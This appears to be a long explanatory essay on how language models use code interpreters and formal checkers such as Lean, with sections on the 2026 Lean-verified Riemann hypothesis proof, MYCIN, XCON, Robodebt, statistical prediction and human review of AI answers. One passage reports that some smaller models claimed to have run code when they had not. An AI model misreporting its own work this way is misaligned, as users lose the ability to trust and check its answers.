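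As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an interpreter doesn't catch translation errors of this kind. They were also the most common failure in the study by Tong and colleagues, where 70% of the failed programs ran to the end and returned a wrong answer. Another 9% had a syntax error, 12% crashed and 9% ran out of time. Software can detect these last three kinds of failure and prompt the model to try again, as Ran and colleagues did for up to five attempts. It can't detect a wrong answer without some independent way to check it.

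When stronger models make mistakes, they are more likely to have used a familiar method where it doesn't apply. Ran and colleagues changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual formula no longer held. In cases where the model had solved the original problem, the weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the altered versions and the strongest failed 3%. The 3% is probably too low, since GPT-5.5 proposed most of the changes and the researchers kept only altered problems that a leading model could solve.

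A program does make such mistakes easier to find. One problem about smoke spreading on an overcast night specified a set of coefficients attributed to Turner. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its code contained a different set, by Briggs. With a prose answer, a reader would have had only the model's statement to rely on. Because the executed program produced the number, a reader who knows the subject can check which coefficients went into it, though not why the model chose them.

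### How models choose between words and code

A user can tell a model to write a program, but many systems leave the choice to the model. *CodeSteer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o with a code interpreter correctly solved easy multiplication problems in words and hard ones in code. On medium-difficulty problems, it often used words and was sometimes wrong. To choose well, a model has to predict whether it will make a mistake, an ability the first section called discrimination. This ability matters most on medium-difficulty problems, where the model is right often enough to seem reliable.

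The same paper gives two well-known examples in which GPT-4o failed in words but succeeded when told to use code: deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". It also gives an example in which the model failed with code but partly solved the problem in words. Code is therefore not always the better choice, though for plain arithmetic a short program takes so little effort that there is hardly any reason to avoid it.

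A model can use both words and code within one answer, so it doesn't have to choose between them at the start. Chen, Ma and colleagues did this in 2022 for questions such as when two trains will meet. The program returned 2.05 hours, and the model then converted that to a time of day in words. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), ordinary models planned and interpreted in words and used code for exact calculations, searches and checks, seeing the results as they went. Given a few examples to learn from, they matched or exceeded reasoning models on a range of tasks. This suggests that an interpreter can replace some of the long chains of thought that reasoning models write.

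A model that can run code doesn't always take its answer from the code's output. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) compares other models with THINC, which it trains to reason mainly in code. Several of the other models often gave a final answer that appeared nowhere in the interpreter's output, which means that they had run code but taken the answer from their reasoning in words. On one problem from the 2026 AIME competition, THINC began with a single rearrangement, $a+b+ab = (a+1)(b+1)-1$, and did the rest in a series of programs, each correcting the one before.

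A model may also claim to have run code when it hasn't. Ran and colleagues searched the responses in their study for such claims and confirmed ten, all from smaller models. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They searched for particular phrases and left out the models' hidden reasoning, so there may have been more. A user can check such a claim against a log of what the interpreter ran, but not from the answer alone.

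## What does a formal checker add to a model's reasoning?

A formal checker accepts or rejects a finished answer by fixed rules, whereas a Python interpreter runs a program whether or not it solves the problem correctly. Checking is often far easier than solving. Finding the factors of a large number may take millions of trial divisions, but confirming them takes one multiplication. A model can therefore propose answers while an exact checker filters them. The model's mistakes then take up time and may mean that no answer is found, but wrong answers don't get through. This holds only if the checker itself is correct, which the faulty test suites discussed earlier were not.

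### Plans that a program can reject

Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls what models do "approximate retrieval", designed a planning method around this division of labour. He and his colleagues described it in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). It works in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. The model or a separate program rewrites the plan in a format that the critics can read.
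3. The critics examine it. Hard critics test what must be true, such as whether every action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
4. A controller collects the objections and adds them to the prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The model proposes putting B on C, moving C to the table, and putting A on B. The critic simulates the plan and rejects the second step because C can't move with B on top of it. The model then proposes moving C to the table, putting A on B, and putting B on C. This plan fails at the third step because B can't move with A on top of it. On its third attempt, the model proposes moving C to the table, putting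 B on C, and putting A on B, and the critic accepts the plan.

Any plan that passes the critics is valid according to their description of the world, which somebody has to write and check. However, the model may never propose a valid plan. In tests by Kambhampati's group, GPT-4 solved about a third of such block problems on one attempt and 82% within 15 rounds of criticism. If every problem had been equally hard and every round independent, 15 rounds would have solved nearly all of them (1 − 0.65¹⁵ = 99.8%), so some problems must have remained too hard for the model despite the feedback.

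The models themselves have improved quickly on the group's benchmark, PlanBench. OpenAI's GPT-3 models solved fewer than one in ten of its block problems in 2022. In 2024, the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, and the reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8%. PlanBench also has a version that keeps the logic but replaces the action names with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". This change does not affect a conventional planning program. No ordinary model reached 5% on this version, but o1-preview scored 52.8%. o1-preview solved about 24% of longer block problems, which took at least 20 steps.

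Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models on harder tasks from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Renaming still lowered every model's performance, though less than in earlier studies.

The claim that language models can't plan is therefore less plausible than it once was, but there is still a good reason to use a checker. A model that solves 97.8% of 600 problems gets 13 wrong, and its wrong plans look like its right ones until someone simulates them.

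### When a model checks its own work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler alternative to a formal checker, having the model review its own answers. GPT-4 reviewed its answers to GSM8K problems without any outside information, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers.

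A strong model has little to gain from a careless review. At 95.5% accuracy, it gives about 21 right answers for every wrong one. A review that corrects half the wrong answers adds 2.25 percentage points, but that gain is wiped out if the review also makes about 2.4% of the right answers wrong.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with feedback from exact checkers on arithmetic puzzles, map-colouring problems and planning. Exact checkers improved results substantially, while GPT-4's criticism was unreliable and often made them worse. Most of the improvement remained when the checker gave no explanation and the model just tried again, so the benefit came mainly from rejecting wrong answers.

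Those experiments used models that had not been trained to review their own work. Reasoning models do better, as their recovery from planted errors showed. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and rewarded another for writing good proofs and for grading its own proofs accurately. With a large amount of test-time compute, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Self-checking can evidently become very good, but the grader is still a language model and can miss the same errors as the prover.

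### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, and any new proof can cite them (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Take the earlier statements that every sealed crate is heavy and that crate 7 is not heavy. Once the terms are declared, a proof that crate 7 is not sealed looks like this:

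```lean
theorem not_sealed
    (h1 : ∀ x, Sealed x → Heavy x)
    (h2 : ¬ Heavy crate7) :
    ¬ Sealed crate7 :=
  fun h => h2 (h1 crate7 h)
```

Lean treats a proof of "if P, then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. "Not P" means that a proof of P would lead to a contradiction. The last line assumes a proof `h` that crate 7 is sealed. Applying `h1` to crate 7 and `h` gives a proof that crate 7 is heavy, and `h2` turns that proof into a contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that each function gets the right kind of proof. If the first premise were that every heavy crate is sealed, `h1` would need a proof that crate 7 is heavy, but `h` proves that it is sealed, so Lean would reject the theorem.

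Real proofs rarely spell out every function. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that a large outer layer of Lean translates shorthand and automated steps into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. A mistake in the outer layer or in the model's code can produce a faulty proof, but the kernel then rejects it. In his slides *Lean*, de Moura tells users that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation.

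### What a user still has to trust

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which could have let the kernel accept a false proof. The main protection is to have other people write their own kernels and compare the results, because two programs written separately in different languages are unlikely to contain the same bug. *Lean Kernel Arena* lists test results for kernels written in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and TeX.

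The kernel also accepts axioms without proof. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard ones: equivalent statements are equal, related objects can be treated as one, and an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection. Someone could add a fourth axiom asserting the theorem itself and then "prove" the theorem in one line. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so anyone who checks the list can easily spot the extra one.

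Whether the formal statement matches the intended one is harder to check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. His two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive integers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the Lean statement is false. The file still compiles because it only defines the statement and doesn't prove it.

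A misstated theorem does limited harm if it is false, since no valid proof of it exists, but it does more harm if it happens to be true and easy to prove. For example, if a typing error required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, anyone could prove the theorem, because no number qualifies.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the exceptional groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the list were missing a group, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail.

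### The Riemann Hypothesis

These precautions faced their largest test in November 2026. For a complex number $s$ with real part above 1, the Riemann zeta function is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots,$$

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports research, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a reward of a million dollars.

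In August 2026, a research version of Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it proved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported at the time that neither people nor AI had come any closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. They worked together for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search towards certain ideas, and Claude developed the arguments. Alpöge said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

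He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, almost seven times as much code as Mathlib contains, but no conventional paper. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their statement follows four questions that Buzzard had published nine days before the announcement of the verdict:

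| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts had already examined |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate programs compared the theorem with the definition and found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels in different programming languages accepted it |

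The definition fits on one line. In ordinary notation, it is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The statement would be false without the second condition, because −2 is a zero whose real part isn't ½. The third condition is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function is undefined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof.

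The third question matters because the meaning of a name could easily be changed somewhere in 17 million lines. The verifiers therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis without proving it, then compared Alpöge's theorem with that statement. They also ran the kernels on an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could interfere with the checks.

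*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks done at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five passed only after Sutherland raised the step limit.

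The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the exported proof. But Sutherland's log shows that run as unfinished on 20 November, and a 22 November update to *Гипотеза Римана*, a report on the Russian site iXBT, describes it as still running. Someone else may have completed the check first. The discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every file one at a time, and other kernels had accepted the whole export.

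Independent kernels would not catch a flaw in the logical rules they all implement. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof, but the kernels themselves checked the proof, and he published the files and commands so that others could repeat the checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them and found no errors. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything being wrong was about zero.

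The communities certified only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's log also covers four other theorems, including the same claim for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" sometimes refers to the claim for a still wider class, which the proof doesn't cover.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

Anyone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true can now use it. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming it, and those results no longer depend on a conjecture. The kernel's check is enough for this, whether or not Claude's account of its own reasoning was faithful.

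But the verdict doesn't show which ideas make the proof work or what else they could solve. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics involved. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he wrote that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and said that a widely reported figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. Because a kernel accepts useless steps as long as they are valid, a reader has to find the argument among them.

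Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the methods, according to unwire.hk. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that an unnamed team of mathematicians cut the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. If that is right, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, and the reader who needed 24 years could finish in a little over five weeks, though they might not understand every line of Lean they read.

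The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded the prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but kept to the principles behind the rules, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute expects the path to understanding to be arduous.

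This position is compatible with trusting the kernels, because the institute set up the prizes partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, and a certificate alone doesn't do that. International Business Times reports a similar reaction from the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited to see a solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from an AI system.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

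In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of which came with formal proofs. Buzzard puts the share with any Lean code at around 45%, though he also counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40%. In about 38 of those 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code at least addresses the main theorem in the other 250 or so papers, roughly a third of the total.

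One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the full conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" might think a computer had checked a proof of the whole conjecture, which OpenAI never claimed.

By 12 November, three manuscripts had been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. A kernel is good at catching this kind of error. Three withdrawals among more than 400 papers without code is a low rate, but it counts only errors found in about five weeks. No one had yet systematically checked the papers with code against Buzzard's four questions, although he had no reason to expect those papers to fail.

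The formal statement is also at issue in OpenAI's earlier announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Independent kernels accepted the Lean proof, but mathematicians dispute whether the theorem answers the original prize question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. A kernel can't settle that dispute because it checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem as stated.

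Models can now write formal proofs much faster than people can examine the definitions in them. In August 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a single textbook page took days or weeks. A year later, Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome the new tools but warn that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage. One risk is that later proofs, for example in the classification of finite simple groups, may build on definitions that no person has read.

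### Why most questions have no such checker

De Moura told The Peterman Post that Lean can verify whatever a user can express in mathematics. That includes some practical work, especially in software, where a theorem might state that a program never reveals a password. Before AI, proving a program correct cost about ten times as much as writing it, so companies did it only for critical code such as cryptography. Faster proof-writing should lower that cost, but someone still has to decide exactly what the program should do and write it down correctly.

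Most questions are difficult to state in a form that a formal checker can test. A planning program can check a travel itinerary against dates, opening hours and a budget, but not against the wish for a relaxing week. A doctor can't state "this patient has pneumonia" as a theorem, because the diagnosis depends on evidence from the world rather than on axioms. People usually check the answers in such cases, though their checking has its own weaknesses.

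Even the warehouse problem has no complete checker. If a model wrote the theorem (347 − 19) × 286 = 93,808, Lean would accept it, but Lean would also accept 347 × 286 − 19 = 99,223, because both equations are true. Someone has to understand that the warehouse sent back 19 crates, not 19 single items, to know which equation answers the question.

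## Where do explicit procedures fail?

Even a perfectly executed program gives a wrong answer if its writer misread the question. Outside mathematics, it is also often the case that nobody has a complete set of correct rules to write down. Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to turn human specialists' knowledge into code.

### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules collected from specialists, mostly of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Stanford University's MYCIN had several hundred rules for choosing antibiotics. One rule is roughly that a round bacterium that grows in chains and turns purple with a standard stain is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

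MYCIN did well when Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each, from MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them.

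| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the test shows it was about as good as the specialists, not better. The 35% of its ratings that were unfavourable partly reflect disagreement among the raters. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight raters. The other four would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

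MYCIN worked from written case summaries, so people had already examined the patients and decided which facts to record. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that it ran only in a research setting. It never entered routine clinical use. Yu and colleagues did not settle whether doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible. Its rules also needed continual updating as researchers reported new uses and side effects of drugs, according to *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980).

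Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed abruptly on matters their rules didn't cover. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). When MYCIN was given the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of diarrhoea first. MYCIN had no rule about the diarrhoea, and its output didn't warn the user of the gap.

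### XCON and the cost of exceptions

XCON, originally called R1, was a commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers individually, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. XCON checked each order, added what was missing and drew diagrams showing where about 90 components should go. DEC had tried and failed to automate this job with conventional programs.

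In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University describes building XCON. The first version took about three months and had 250 rules, which were enough for simple orders. He guessed that this was half of what it needed, but five months later it had 750. The special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. DEC's experts couldn't list these cases in advance and mostly remembered them when they saw XCON make a mistake. For two parts of the job, they wrongly swore that they had told McDermott everything.

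In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details that human staff didn't normally specify. DEC then expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right, but between May and December 1980, DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings, and another fifth came from data entry errors. The rest, covering roughly 24% of orders, came from faults in XCON's rules or its parts database.

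One complaint was about a feature that worked as designed. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But the factory didn't want them added. It assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so XCON's diagrams for these orders were useless there. McDermott had to extend the program to configure such orders a second time without the added parts.

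XCON improved a great deal, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon*. But DEC kept changing its products, so the rules had to change too. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to modify that DEC designed a new rule language for its successor.

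DEC employee Stephen Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain their expert system XCON themselves. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who built a similar system at AT&T, write in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that XCON's most serious drawback is the effort of keeping its rules current and consistent.

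Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to overcome the brittleness of expert systems. He thought they failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, and that a team could write it down fact by fact. By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. It found some specialised uses but never became the general common-sense reasoner Lenat wanted. Language models later acquired much everyday knowledge by training on text, without anyone listing the facts, but there is no guarantee that a model has learned a particular fact or will use it.

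### Robodebt

A missing rule in XCON eventually led to a computer configuration that nobody could build, and someone reported the problem. But when Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a wrong rule, the people affected often had no easy way to prove the mistake.

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only annual totals. To recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, the Department of Human Services relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the government regulator APRA. Averaging spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. The scheme then based the person's debt on the difference between this average and the income they had reported while on benefits, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key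 source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

In a simplified example with invented rates, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A student works for half the year without claiming anything, then stops work and studies for the other half.

| | 13 fortnights working | 13 fortnights studying |
|---|---|---|
| actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
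| benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $100 |
| apparent overpayment | none | $400 |

The student earned $26,000 in the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100, so the calculation gives an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights. The student is billed $5,200 despite owing nothing.

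The arithmetic is correct, and the result would be correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. A programmer who tested the rule only on people with steady jobs would find no errors. But many people on benefits have irregular work, and students are especially likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the official inquiry, makes this point in an article for Austaxpolicy.

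Such a rule is consistent, since it gives the student the same bill every time. But the code made the same mistake for everybody whose earnings were uneven in the same way, whereas officials working through payslips by hand would have made different mistakes in different cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from a pilot in April 2015 until November 2019, when the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over that time, and quotes the Commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

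People chose the averaging rule and kept it, so software alone doesn't explain why the scheme lasted four years. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals rejected the method in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. Automation let people apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of cases without an official having to look at each one and notice that the student had been out of work.

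### When a simple formula beats an expert

Despite the failure of Robodebt, a large body of psychological research suggests that decisions about people should not always be left to human judgement. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas on questions such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them.

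Grove, Zald and colleagues confirmed the pattern in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), which combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, but the formula is usually cheaper.

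The formulas don't have to be sophisticated. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that simply adding up a few relevant measurements, with equal weights, often beats expert judgement. Suppose a university scores applicants on grades and on a test, puts both on the same scale, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between them. A formula that counts grades twice as heavily as the test then produces scores that correlate at 0.98 with those from equal weights:

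$$\frac{\text{cov}(2g+t,\;g+t)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(2g+t)\,\text{var}(g+t)}} = \frac{4.5}{\sqrt{7\times 3}} \approx 0.98.$$

The two formulas would rank most applicants in almost the same order, so finding the ideal weights matters little. Choosing what to measure matters much more, and Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the measurements. One reason is that people are inconsistent. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements often predicts better than the expert does, because it weighs the same facts in the same way every time.

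This is the best case for explicit procedures in human affairs, but it depends on conditions that the earlier examples lacked. The outcome has to be clear, such as whether a student graduates, so that researchers can tell which predictions were right, whereas MYCIN's raters couldn't agree on the right treatment. Somebody has to measure the relevant inputs. Robodebt needed fortnightly earnings but used an annual total. The setting also has to be stable enough for past cases to resemble future ones, and DEC's changing products kept making XCON's rules obsolete.

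Even in a stable setting, a formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. However, experts who are allowed to override a formula tend to find such exceptions too often, which may partly explain why they do worse overall.

### Finding the rule from examples

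In all these cases, people wrote the rules or chose the measurements. A computer can also search for a rule itself, and the ARC puzzles test how well this works. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

A system can solve a grid puzzle by writing a program that reproduces the examples and running it on the new input, or by predicting the output directly without stating a rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two methods by training versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kinds of puzzle. Each method failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. The pattern stayed much the same when they retrained the models from different random starting points, so chance differences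 in training don't explain it.

Programs did worse than direct prediction at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical, but better at counting and at combining several ideas. In the largest experiment, programs solved 38% of the puzzles and direct prediction solved 43%. A combined system that used direct prediction only when no program reproduced the examples solved 56.75%. This was close to the average person's 60.2%, though the best people solved about 98%.

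A program can be tested on the examples, which is an advantage over a direct guess, but a program that passes can still be wrong. If a hidden rule turns 2 into 4 and 0 into 0, it might double the number or square it, and the two rules give different answers for 3. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that reproduced every example were wrong on the new grid.

The technical report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) states that all the top systems that year combined the two methods, and that the best systems using only one scored around 40%. The combined approach also led the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, in February 2026. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle: 8 from reasoning in words, 10 from pictures of the grids and 11 from programs.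 Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates' reasoning together and chose two answers to submit.

The system scored 72.9% at about $39 a puzzle, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at about $16. Much of the difficulty was in choosing among the candidates. On the hardest puzzles, most candidates often agreed on the same wrong rule, so a majority vote would have failed. The judges solved seven more test grids than a vote did. Land also tried a judge that checked only whether each candidate's reasoning was logical, but this didn't work well because a rule can logically explain all the examples and still not be the intended one. He expected the advantage of such combinations to shrink as single models improved, and newly released models had already narrowed the gap.

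### When nobody has decided what the rule is

Many practical decisions have no rule to find until somebody chooses one, unlike ARC puzzles, whose designers have already chosen the rule. Robodebt's calculation, for example, would have been right under a law that based benefits on annual income. Better code or a stronger model can't work out from payroll data whether to count income by the fortnight or by the year. Legislators have to decide that by weighing prompt help for people who lose their jobs against simpler administration.

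In medicine, the disagreement may be about how to weigh two kinds of harm. The doctors who had treated the patients in the MYCIN study never missed a treatable infection, partly because they prescribed two or three drugs at once in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. More drugs protect against more possible infections but expose the patient to more side effects. Experiments can estimate both risks, but they can't determine how many cases of side effects are worth accepting to avoid one missed infection.

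Other rules are deliberately vague. A law may require people to take "reasonable care", or courts to act in a child's best interests, because the legislators couldn't foresee every case and didn't want to bind courts to a formula. A programmer who turns such a standard into code must settle questions that the law leaves open. A language model can apply the standard as written without anyone settling those questions first, so it can be used where a program can't, but courts and citizens then have no fixed rule to inspect.

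## Do people catch a model's mistakes when they have the last word?

Many organisations let a model suggest an answer and leave the decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. But the person may also overrule answers that were right, as GPT-4 did when it reviewed its own work. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, and the person corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers but spoils a share $f$ of its right ones. The final accuracy is

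$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,c,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $c/f$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. If the model is right 90% of the time, the person has to correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones. At 99%, the ratio has to exceed 99. Useful supervision therefore gets harder as models improve.

### People with AI against the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with its help. Most of the systems were not language models. In more than 95% of cases, the person made the final decision.

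The researchers used Hedges' $g$ to combine measures such as accuracy and error. It is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.64 is equivalent to moving an average person up to about the 74th percentile.

| People with AI, compared with | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
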